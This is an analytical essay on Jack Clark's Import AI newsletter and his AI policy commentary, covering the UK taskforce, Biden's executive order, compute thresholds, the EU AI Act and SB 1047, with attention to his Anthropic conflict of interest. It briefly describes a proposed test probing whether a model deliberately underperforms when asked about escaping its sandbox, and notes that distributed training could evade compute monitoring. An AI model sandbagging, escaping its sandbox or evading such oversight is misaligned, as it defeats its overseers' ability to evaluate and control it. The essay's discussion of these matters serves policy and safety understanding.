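# Import AI's coverage of AI policy, regulation and legislation

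## The newsletter, its author and his policy work

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Its author, Jack Clark, is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Most of his coverage is technical, but he also comments on laws, summits and government plans for AI. For nearly all of the newsletter's life he has worked in AI policy and communications, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he has served on several public advisory bodies. Anthropic was founded in 2021, about when governments started drafting rules for companies like it, so Clark has a stake in the rules he covers.

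### What is in an issue

Clark (2016) sent out the first *Import AI* on 1 August 2016. He had reached issue 477 by 19 October 2026, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks, and the archive on his website now goes up to *Import AI 482*.

Readership figures come from biographical notes, which speakers tend to supply themselves. *Jack Clark*, a profile from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives more than 10,000 readers in text that dates from his time at OpenAI. A second OECD biography, from 2022, gives more than 25,000. Clark later gave a figure of 70,000 a week on his own site. For 2026, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and *Unfinished Revolutions*, from Oxford's Schwarzman Centre, both give more than 100,000 a week. These two notes are almost word for word the same, so they probably count as one source.

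On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark describes his aim as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people, which he considers the greatest challenge of the century. He sees information asymmetry, where one side of a relationship knows much more than the other, as the obstacle. He believes that if those gaps are closed, people will "naturally" build what they need to keep society stable, a large claim that he does not argue for there. The idea explains why a digest of research papers also covers governments. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), his remarks to the UN Security Council, Clark complained that without agreed ways to test AI systems, companies "enjoy an information advantage when dealing with governments".

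*Import AI 410*, from 2025, has all the usual parts: a greeting, an essay on AI policy, five short items and a piece of fiction. The items cover a set of maths problems for training models, a forecast of data-centre power demand, a $50 million investment in a start-up, a test of virology knowledge and a system for automating robot experiments. Each has a headline, a one-line gloss, a summary and a link to the source. All the summaries except the one on the start-up include quotations. Four of the five items also have a passage headed "Why this matters", in which Clark gives his own view.

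In his item on a virology test, Clark describes the test and its results before commenting on them. The test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. To keep it hard, its makers threw out any question that more than two thirds of experts could answer with Google. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. Clark then writes, in "Why this matters", that AI systems are good at a broad range of things, some of them frightening, and that tests like this one give a signal about the frightening ones.

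By then, though, Clark has already given his opinion. In the headline he wrote that there is "probably a scaling law for bioweapon design", meaning that the dangerous ability grows predictably as models get bigger. The scores he quotes are not enough to establish such a law, because they compare only one model with human experts. Halfway through the item he writes that "we should be sweating nervously". "Why this matters" is the best place to start looking for Clark's verdict on a paper or a bill, but his opinions can appear in the rest of the item too.

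The issue ends with fiction, under the heading "Tech Tales". In this story, pest controllers in 2028 clear small rogue AI agents from companies' networks. Clark adds a note on his inspirations, which include a friend who used to remove termites.

In the first ten issues, Clark wrote short paragraphs on whatever had interested him that week, without the "Why this matters" sections and stories he added later. He mentioned policy in passing. In issue 3 he noted that a member of an American Bar Association ethics committee thought lawyers might want to regulate the companies that build their AI tools. In issue 7 he welcomed a Canadian grant of about C$94 million for research in Montreal.

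### Three ways policy appears

The most common kind is an ordinary item about a document or an event. In *Import AI 473* (2026), for example, Clark summarised a paper by RAND, an American research institute, on how the United States should approach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The item mostly reported RAND's views. RAND's main advice was to spend money now to keep options open, and Clark went through the parts of the plan: investment in safety, tools to monitor AI at home and abroad, an overhaul of the security services, and help for citizens and firms to adapt.

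Sometimes Clark writes a longer essay inside an issue. The one in issue 410 is about how hard AI policy is for people who believe that the technology could end the world. He asks the reader to imagine a senior official who already has a land war, a trade crisis and a pile of classified briefings to deal with when an earnest young researcher turns up to announce that everyone may die. Then he prices the official's options:

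- Export controls anger a very large industry and add to tensions between countries.
- New government bodies take people or money away from other causes.
- Voluntary commitments mean bargaining with companies that have more staff and better information, and an official who succeeds will face accusations of having sold out to them.
- Legislation costs the most, because it needs a broad coalition and leaves its sponsors open to attack for years afterwards.

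At the end, the researcher thanks the official for buying a little time and says the danger has grown since. Clark doesn't recommend a particular rule. He says he only wants to show why most of the available options look inadequate to people who fear the worst, not to excuse policymakers or criticise those who lobby them.

He also posts some policy writing on his website outside the numbered series, including his remarks to the Security Council, where he spoke as an invited representative of the industry. Since then, he has also given whole issues of the newsletter over to lectures. *Import AI 458* consists of a talk at Oxford and a short story. *Import AI 477* (2026) reprints a lecture from the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, in which he told economists and bankers that the "singularity", a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to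 keep pace, had begun. Although subscribers received these lectures as issues of Import AI, they are best read as speeches, because he wrote them to persuade a particular audience and they do not summarise anyone else's work.

### From reporter to Anthropic

Clark began as a journalist. He covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers) for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, and claims to have been the only reporter in the world on either beat. In the newsletter's fourth issue, on 22 August 2016, he announced that he was joining OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director. He wrote that the job was to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would continue the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director.

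Outside the company, he helped found the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on the state of AI, and was involved with it from 2017 to 2024. Its 2021 edition had a chapter on policymaking that surveyed national strategies, public spending and legislative activity. He was also a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, according to CSET's *Jack Clark*, testified in that role before the House Science Committee on the societal and ethical implications of AI.

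Clark co-chaired the OECD's working group on classifying and defining AI systems. Its draft framework, presented by the OECD in February 2021, sorts AI systems along four dimensions according to their effects on public policy, on the reasoning that different types of system raise very different problems. A lawmaker who wants to regulate AI has to decide which systems the law covers, and a classification is a place to start. According to ITIF's *Jack Clark*, a biography from an American technology think tank, he also co-chaired an OECD group on AI and computing power.

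Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its head of policy. In the following years he contributed to a white paper on the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give academics shared computing power and data, and joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had provided for in a 2020 act. The U.S. Department of Commerce named him among the committee's first 27 members, who were to advise the president on American competitiveness, the state of the science and the workforce. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia also had people on the committee, as did academia and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Clark dates his membership from 2021, but the department called these appointments the committee's first, and *CCC Council Member David Danks Appointed* (Hunter, 2022) reported them on 14 April 2022. The committee first met on 4 May.

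The UN Security Council met on 18 July 2023 to discuss AI. Its official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), identifies Clark as an invited briefer and co-founder of Anthropic. According to the United Nations' summary, he said governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He argued that people can misuse AI systems and that nobody fully understands how the systems behave. He suggested thinking of AI as a kind of human labour that a few companies can sell at the speed of a computer, which would give those companies great political leverage. He called on governments to invest in testing and evaluation, and warned that the world otherwise risked regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

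In a preface to the published text, he went further than many people who worry about AI safety. He wrote that even if researchers fully solved the safety problem, a concentration of power in AI companies could destabilise society so badly that the solution might not matter much.

In early 2026, Anthropic announced that Clark would become Head of Public Benefit and lead a new Anthropic Institute, which combines the company's teams for stress-testing models, studying their use in society and tracking their economic effects. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the public policy team, which argues Anthropic's case on matters such as model safety, transparency and export controls. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) still used Clark's new title in September, in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. The ITU also uses that title in listing him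 as a member of its commission on AI.

The move took Clark out of the department that deals with legislation. It also made his paid work more like the newsletter, since Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company is learning about the challenges of powerful AI.

### The conflict of interest

Clark reports on rules that would bind Anthropic and that the company tries to shape. In 2024, for instance, it wrote letters about SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of very large models. Clark ran the company's policy work until 2026, and as a co-founder he still stands to gain or lose with Anthropic.

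This is a reason to check the coverage for slant, but not proof of it. A reader who distrusts Clark's account of the RAND paper can follow the link and read the paper. Omissions are much harder to catch, because the reader would have to learn about a missing bill from another source. Clark presumably also knew a good deal about Anthropic's dealings with officials that he could not print.

One argument for reading him is his position. Anthropic says its institute "has access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" (frontier systems are the most capable of their time). If officials are short of information, an insider who writes for them every week is useful in a way that an outsider could hardly match. But this argument depends on the insider's candour, which outsiders cannot easily check.

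Clark does not always argue in his company's obvious interest. In the Security Council speech, he named Claude alongside ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products of the corporate control he was warning about. A sceptic might answer that better testing is a convenient remedy for a company that already employs people to test its models, and critics have since accused Anthropic itself of regulatory capture.

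Clark discloses on the newsletter's Substack page that he co-founded Anthropic. He describes it there more favourably than OpenAI, his former employer, calling Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI "an AI deployment company". The greeting at the top of an issue does not mention Anthropic. In issues 410, 473, 477 and 482 and *Import AI 476* (2026), it is a version of the line about coffee and reader feedback.

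Issue 410 shows the gap. Clark reported an International Energy Agency forecast that the world's data-centre capacity would rise from about 100 gigawatts to about 225 by 2030, and said he thought it was too low. As evidence, he first cited Anthropic, which had told the White House science office that the United States would need about 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 to train frontier models. He also cited a Berkeley study with similarly high numbers. He attributed the 50-gigawatt figure to Anthropic, but did not remind readers that he had co-founded the company, or that the figure came from its advice to government on a subject where it wants policy to change. In the issue's opening essay, he warned that corporate interests will typically fight new AI laws or try to shape them to their advantage, again without mentioning that he worked for one of those interests.

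Clark has been franker since. When he introduced the Bangkok lecture in October 2026, he described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, a principal agent behind it and a translator between communities, and said he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability". In the introduction, he accepts responsibility for the technology but does not mention what Anthropic could gain or lose from the rules that the policymakers in his audience might write.

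## Public computing, the UK summit and the US executive order, 2021–2023

Clark's main policy idea in these years was that governments should examine AI systems themselves rather than depend on what companies choose to tell them. He also thought governments should pay for computing so that people outside a few companies could build and study large models. Both ideas predate ChatGPT, and they explain much of what he wrote about the 2023 UK summit and US executive order.

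### Measuring AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out the first idea in detail. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark complained that AI kept taking governments by surprise. Facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software had reached the public before officials had good ways to check them, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology for well over a decade. Officials got information by calling in some experts, which was slow and haphazard.

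The paper separates measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement to detect changes. Its main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested products from five companies and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both studies covered a single point in time, and companies keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously.

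They also wanted governments to follow research before it turned into products. Officials could count papers in each field, track scores on standard tests and estimate how much computing each published result had needed. Researchers test computer vision on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and on harder versions of it, one of natural images that confuse AI systems and another of cartoons, sculptures and the like. By tracking scores on all of them, officials could tell whether the systems were becoming more reliable or only better at the usual test.

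Governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies did some of the work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark gave six uses for the results:

- checking whether products comply with regulation, such as the EU's AI law, which was then a proposal
- ranking products for fairness or energy use, so that companies compete to do well
- giving impact assessments a common standard that industry has not written for itself
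- comparing the strengths of different countries
- directing research money, for instance to a field that is progressing fast with little attention
- giving early warning of change, partly by watching who uses large amounts of computing

The early warning is the weakest part. In a footnote, the authors said that governments should not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. Officials who see only published papers and products on sale will learn little about a model that a company is still training or has kept for its own use. Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) went much further, asking for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, as well as protection for whistleblowers. It argued that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

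Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would release harmful technology that officials had no tools to deal with. Surprised lawmakers would then pass hurried, badly informed laws, and the private sector would pay for measurement that suited its commercial interests. They expected only "some version" of this over "the coming years", which makes the predictions hard to score. The last prediction could apply to Clark's employer, which builds models and also works on ways to test them.

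Clark gave the paper one paragraph in *Import AI 265*. He said it was his own work and asked readers in government to get in touch, because he wanted to help put its proposal into practice. He still supported government monitoring of AI in *GPT2 five years on*, a look back at the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, though he had doubts about much of what people worried about AI safety had pushed for. He noted that OpenAI had already called for such monitoring in its original GPT-2 post, and apologised for sounding like "a single-issue voter".

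### Computing for researchers

In the 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark also wrote that if the cost of computing for some research rose tenfold or a hundredfold, governments should make sure they could still fund some researchers to work at that scale. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was the American plan for doing this. According to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), the institute's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, were among the first to call for it, in late 2019. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) gave as the reason that, without public help, a few large, rich companies would dominate the field. Google, for example, had needed nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena.

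Congress ordered a task force to draw up a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed offering researchers and students shared computing power, data, teaching tools and technical support. The White House announced the final plan on 24 January 2023, in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) reported a cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

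Clark had a small part in the 2021 white paper, as one of several "outside expert reviewers" whom Stanford HAI thanked. In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct*, a statement of 5 November 2023, his company, Anthropic, said it too had supported NAIRR since its founding, along with the CREATE AI Act, a related bill in Congress.

The 2023 executive order started a pilot, but in December 2024 Jha and Gil's *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* still described the full programme as "envisioned". *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, published in the newsletter Interconnects after the 2024 election, warned that federal AI policy might have to start again from nothing. It is unclear whether Congress has since funded the full programme.

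Import AI had very little on NAIRR. Issues 263 to 269, from late summer and autumn 2021, contain no item on it, though that run ended at about the time the white paper came out. In issues 344 to 353, from autumn 2023, Clark mentioned it once, in an aside about a British supercomputer. He did write about the problem that NAIRR was supposed to solve. In issue 263 he said that large models revealed "very significant power asymmetries" and that more people should be able to work on them. In issue 264 he covered Mistral, Stanford software meant to make it easier for universities to train language models.

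### The UK taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million to work on large, general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The government first gave it the job of speeding up the country's own AI capability (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). When it named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, it said the taskforce would lead research on AI safety (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

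Clark (2023), in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, offered it a work plan. He posted the essay on his website on 5 July and ran it in the newsletter five days later, as a "Special Essay" in *Import AI 334*. He was on paternity leave, and warned twice that his views might not match Anthropic's. He ranked the taskforce's possible jobs from P0 to P3:

- P0, without which nothing else would be useful: the ability to question any frontier model and study its answers. For about 90% of this work, Clark thought, an API (the connection through which outside software uses a model) would be enough. The taskforce would need a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, only if there was no API.
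- P1, high priorities: tests for dangerous uses, especially where officials could check the answers against classified information, and tests for misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its makers did not intend.
- P2, worth some effort: tests of effects on society, a better science of evaluation, a summary of the field every six months, and ideas for regulation.
- P3, nice to have: research grants, which in his view could also be "a spectacular waste of time and money".

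As an example of a misalignment test, Clark suggested asking a model about its sandbox, the closed environment where testers keep it, and how someone might break out. The testers would look for signs that the model was deliberately giving worse answers than it could. He admitted that the example might turn out to be "wrong/dumb".

He wanted tests to come before rules, partly because he thought good tests were much harder to develop than officials realized. In hundreds of conversations, he wrote, policymakers had assumed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. If the taskforce tried hard to develop them and struggled, he argued, that would be worth knowing. He also thought that a new body makes enemies inside government when it proposes regulations, and that it is more likely to propose good ones once it can measure what it cares about.

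The staff he listed total 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers. Without technical staff, he warned, a public body would get "brainwashed" by industry or produce papers too vague to use. He believed AI companies were on course for "mass regulatory capture", and hoped instead for a "public option" for superintelligence. He meant that the public, universities and governments should have more say in how companies deploy it, not that the state should run it.

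By late October the government was preparing for its summit at Bletchley Park. *Import AI 346* led with the government's report on the risks of generative AI, which drew partly on the intelligence services. The report forecast that over the next 18 months the technology would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". Criminals would commit more fraud and clone more voices, for example. Terrorists could use AI for propaganda and planning, but the difficulty of getting physical materials would still hold them back. Without questioning the forecast, Clark commented that companies were building "everything machines", which would do bad things as well as good ones.

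Clark then discussed a speech that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given on 26 October, and noted that Sunak had swapped the usual optimism for "constructive pessimism". Sunak had said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely. He promised more work on testing models, an AI safety institute, an international panel to report on the science, and almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer that researchers and businesses could use. Clark added his note on NAIRR here, calling the supercomputer a very similar idea to the American one, which "seems equally sensible". He did not mention that he had reviewed the Stanford white paper or that Anthropic supported the plan. He also did not mention his own proposal for the taskforce, though Sunak's first two promises were close to it.

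The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Anthropic reported that the 28 countries represented, including China, issued a declaration on the benefits and risks of AI and agreed to support an international assessment of the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to the abilities of its models. Clark did not write a separate item about the declaration in issues 347 to 353.

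At the summit, Britain announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's technical staff had already been testing frontier models privately, including Anthropic's, and Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated government engagement it had taken part in. This is close to Clark's P0 and P1. However, Clark had imagined a government allowing a company to release a model only if official experts tested it first, and Anthropic mentions no such power. He had also ranked regular reports on the state of the field fairly low, because they could become "potemkin policy work", but Sunak made an international one a centrepiece.

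None of this proves that Clark influenced the taskforce. Ministers had given it a safety remit before he wrote, and he was surely not the only person advising it. The praise for its testing also comes from one of the companies it tested.

### The executive order and the argument about power

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. It ran to more than 100 pages. Biden told government departments to appoint chief AI officers, and told NIST to develop tests of models' capabilities and safety and guidance on building them securely. He also started the NAIRR pilot and required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

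In issue 347 of Import AI, Clark mentioned the order in one sentence, along with the Bletchley summit and a code of conduct for AI companies from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. All three appeared only as background to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper by academics from several countries. The academics wanted companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research money on safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to audit AI systems during training, monitor large computing clusters, consider licences for powerful systems and give regulators the power to pause a system's development.

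Clark called many of these recommendations sensible and saw them as part of a contest for power. He argued that a handful of companies know far more than anyone else about a technology that will shape the future, and that people who already hold political power find this threatening, so they want to see the technology and, if it endangers them, "nullify it". He saw proposals for audits and licences as early signs of much bigger fights. He added that AI policy would be simpler if many more organisations built frontier models, and that the lack of such organisations was "a policy choice" by governments that had not invested in basic research and supercomputers.

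Clark's claim that governments had a choice is well supported. Stanford's experts had been asking for public computing since 2019, and the task force had estimated its cost ten months before this issue. But NAIRR was for researchers and students, and $2.6 billion spread over six years and a whole country's universities probably would not have produced many rivals to OpenAI. Money for computing is not enough either. Clark had written in issue 269 that training even a multi-billion-parameter model takes good engineers, patience and great data. In July he had advised the British taskforce not to learn to train large models, because doing so was too expensive and too poorly documented.

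It is also doubtful that more developers would make policy simpler. They would give officials more sources of information and leave each company with less political leverage, but regulators would have more laboratories to watch. Two issues later, in number 349, Clark covered DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training one model on several separate groups of computers that communicate 500 times less than usual. He noted that DeepMind had tried it only on small models, of up to 400 million parameters, but concluded that the more practical such methods become, "the less governable the AI sector becomes". He said something similar in issue 352 about software that runs a language model across several phones. These items are about technology that spreads control of AI, while issue 347 is about the number of companies, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but he never explained how policy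 could get simpler as control became more dispersed.

The claim about motives is weaker, because academics wrote the paper and Clark offered no evidence that they were defending anyone's political power. Their case rests on what the models might do, and a dangerous model would be no safer if fifty companies could build it. Clark also had an interest in blaming governments for a concentration of power that benefits Anthropic. The paper also demanded that companies commit to detailed scaling policies open to independent scrutiny. Clark did not mention that Anthropic already had a scaling policy or that Amodei had just presented it at Bletchley.

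Anthropic's official statement was very different from Issue 347. The company welcomed each of the order, the G7 code and the summit declaration, and asked for more money for NIST. It shared Clark's concern about small numbers of powerful companies, and argued that independent tests would let firms with fewer resources compete with large ones on safety. But it did not blame governments for the shortage of developers or describe regulation as a struggle for power. Its summary of the order left out the reporting duty, the part that would most directly affect a company like Anthropic. Even so, the statement roughly covered what was in the order and why Anthropic liked it, while Clark offered a theory of why governments were acting and wrote almost nothing about what the order required.

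Of the next six issues, 348 to 353, only 351 named the executive order. Clark listed it there with European and Chinese rules as an example of the push for more control over AI. The item was about Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous project for sharing models where no authority can censor them, and Clark argued that controls provoke people into finding ways around them. The omission is odd in 349, where he wrote that much of AI policy relies on monitoring large, densely connected groups of computers. Biden's order had just created a reporting rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model, but Clark did not say how DiLoCo might affect that rule.

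## Computing thresholds, the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047, 2024

Clark wrote about computing thresholds in March 2024, five months after Biden's order had set one. The EU had by then agreed on one ten times lower, and California legislators were working on a bill with both a threshold and a cost test. In a post on his website, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark worked out how much computing at the European and American thresholds would cost, and he summarized the post in *Import AI 367*. The California bill, which Anthropic was trying to change, does not appear in the twenty 2024 issues listed at the end of this section.

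### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, for example in hiring, are legal if the provider meets requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. Makers of chatbots mainly have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for most other software.

The law has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, secure it against attack, report serious incidents and disclose the model's energy use.

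An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

When the Act was still a proposal, Whittlestone and Clark had cited it as a law that would need better tests. In issue 364, in early 2024, Clark discussed the staff who would run such tests. The EU AI Office, which enforces much of the Act, was hiring technical specialists, and Clark estimated their pay at $4,200 to $4,800 a month. He wrote that most internships at technology companies paid $8,000 or more, and that the office wanted more experience than an intern has. He thought low pay would lead directly to regulatory capture, because the office would not get the best staff.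 He acknowledged that his estimate came from a Sunday morning of searching and that he had not worked out the allowances, which may add a good deal to an EU salary.

In the same item, he named Anthropic's Claude 3 among the models the office would need to evaluate. He did not mention his stake in the company or that firms like it help set the wages the EU has to compete with.

### What 10^25 and 10^26 operations cost

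Clark's method was to divide the threshold by the useful work that one chip does in an hour, then multiply by the price of that hour. His main example was the H100, then Nvidia's latest chip for AI. It can do about 2×10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time. (Nvidia's data sheet gives nearly double, but that figure relies on a feature that is rarely any use in training.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Clark assumed that developers get 40% of the maximum:

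- 2×10^15 × 0.4 = 8×10^14 useful operations a second
- 8×10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88×10^18 operations an hour
- 10^26 ÷ 2.88×10^18 = about 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 an hour = about $69 million

A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth of that, or $6.9 million. Clark multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", giving $104 million and $10.4 million. He also calculated that 10^26 operations on the older A100 would cost $119 million before any allowance, assuming 60% efficiency and 80 cents an hour. In the newsletter he printed only the first two figures, without the allowance, rounded to $70 million and $7 million.

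He concluded that the American rule would apply to only a handful of companies, because very few had probably spent $100 million on a single training run. Many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French company Mistral, so he thought the EU would end up regulating "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected when it drafted the law. He also warned that American and European governments would need people who could interpret test results for every model above the thresholds.

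The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions favor a low cost. Clark justified the 8-bit format by noting that some developers, such as Inflection, had trained with it. An H100 runs about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which doubles the cost of 10^26 operations to about $139 million before the allowance.

Two real training runs that Clark covered at about the same time make a better check. In issue 365 he reported that Amazon had spent $65 million training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 4 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 13,760 A100 chips for 48 days. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.8×10^24 operations, about half the European threshold. The chips ran for nearly 16 million hours, so Amazon got about 27% of their maximum speed, less than half of what Clark assumed for that chip. The price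 was about $4.10 per chip-hour, five times his figure, though that may be what Amazon charges the public rather than its own cost. But even at 80 cents per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations at Amazon's speed would have cost about $26 million.

The second run is in issue 367 itself. Databricks spent about $10 million, Clark's figure, training a model called DBRX on 3,072 H100s for two months. That is about $2.20 per chip-hour, very close to Clark's price. However, DBRX uses only 36 billion of its parameters at a time, and Databricks trained it on 12 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2.6×10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European threshold.

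In early 2024, a company probably had to spend several times $10 million to come under the EU's rule, and Clark overestimated how many companies had already done so. He didn't say how many companies the EU had expected to regulate, so his prediction is hard to judge.

Clark's argument gets stronger over time, though, because the threshold is fixed and computing gets cheaper. In issue 375 he put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, thanks to better hardware and better algorithms. Cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold, but better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay under it. Clark's post was about cost, and he did not discuss this second effect.

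He also left out Anthropic, although he said in issue 364 that the European rules would apply to Claude. His examples were Google, Inflection and Mistral.

### Training in many places at once

Clark led issue 367 with a technical paper that he thought could undo this kind of rule. Google's DiPaCo builds on DiLoCo and trains one large model as a set of smaller paths, each on its own group of computers. Google used 256 groups to train paths of 150 million parameters each, and matched an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters in 45% less time. Clark pointed out, as he had with DiLoCo, that much of AI policy relies on monitoring big data centres, and that Google would have to "break AI policy" to train the models it wanted, which were too big for any one data centre.

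He was only partly right about the thresholds. The American and European rules count the operations used to train a model, wherever the computers are. If Google spread a run of 10^26 operations over fifty sites, it would still have to report the run, and a company that size would find it hard to hide. Biden's order also covered large computing clusters, and a developer could more easily avoid that rule by using many small ones. Distributed training mainly makes it harder for the government to catch a developer who does not report.

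Another item in the issue points to a problem with counting training operations. Sakana AI, a start-up, had combined existing models into new ones through automated trial and selection, with very little extra computing. One result, a Japanese maths model with 7 billion parameters, beat some models ten times its size. Clark expected people to recombine most openly available models in this way. If he was right, some capable models would come from a process that adds very little to the count.

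Clark followed distributed training through the rest of the year. Issue 380 covered a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Cambridge and Flower Labs, and issue 381 a 1.1-billion-parameter one that the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three countries. By *Import AI 387*, Prime Intellect had begun training a 10-billion-parameter model. He pointed out in issue 380 that good results at 1.3 billion parameters show only that people can train small models this way, and in issue 387 that the largest models had hundreds of billions. His argument was about where the technology was going, and in 2024 nobody had shown that distributed training worked near either threshold.

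### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letters

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *SB 1047, the Most-Discussed California AI Legislation* described the bill as requiring safety protocols, testing procedures and reporting from any company doing business in the state. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut it down completely, and take care that the model did not cause or enable "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

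The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two tests were close together, since Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. At the chip speed he assumed, the same run would cost $100 million if a chip-hour cost $2.88. Below that price, the cost test would have exempted some models that Biden's order covered. The cost test was meant to reassure start-ups and universities, and it would have protected more developers as computing got cheaper.

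Anthropic wrote to the legislature on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill if amended. It wanted California to punish companies for bad outcomes and leave the choice of precautions mostly to them. Its main requests were to:

- limit enforcement before any harm had happened to a few cases, such as a company that had no safety plan or lied about it
- make the quality of a company's plan a factor in deciding its liability after a catastrophe
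- drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have overseen the law
- drop a "know your customer" rule, under which the owners of large computing clusters would check who was renting them
- narrow the protection for whistleblowers to false statements about the plan and failures to follow it

Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. They removed the new agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns but not all of its requests. On 21 August Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain of this. The letter did not endorse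 the bill. OpenAI opposed it.

Some supporters of the bill accused Anthropic of weakening it. Their point about timing was serious, because a fine after a catastrophe does little good if the harm is very large or permanent, and the company that caused it may not be able to pay. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in keeping regulators out of its decisions before release. In *AI #78*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called the final amendments a mixture of "strict improvements" and "big compromises".

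Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. If officials wrote detailed rules in 2024, companies might put their effort into complying with the wrong ones, whereas liability would give them a reason to find out what did reduce risk. The changes also made the bill easier to defend against the charge that it punished developers for harms that had not happened. I find Anthropic's argument convincing against having the new agency write detailed rules, but much less convincing against enforcement before harm, because a state can require a company to follow its own safety plan without knowing which plan is best.

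Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September despite the concessions, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He was objecting to the threshold, which Anthropic had not asked legislators to remove. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and a year later the legislature passed SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter called a "weaker sequel".

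### What Clark wrote while the bill was moving

Clark did not name SB 1047 in issues 364 to 377, 379 to 382, 386 or 387. The first eighteen run from early March to *Import AI 382* (2024) on 12 August, a period that includes the weeks around Anthropic's first letter. The last two came out after the veto.

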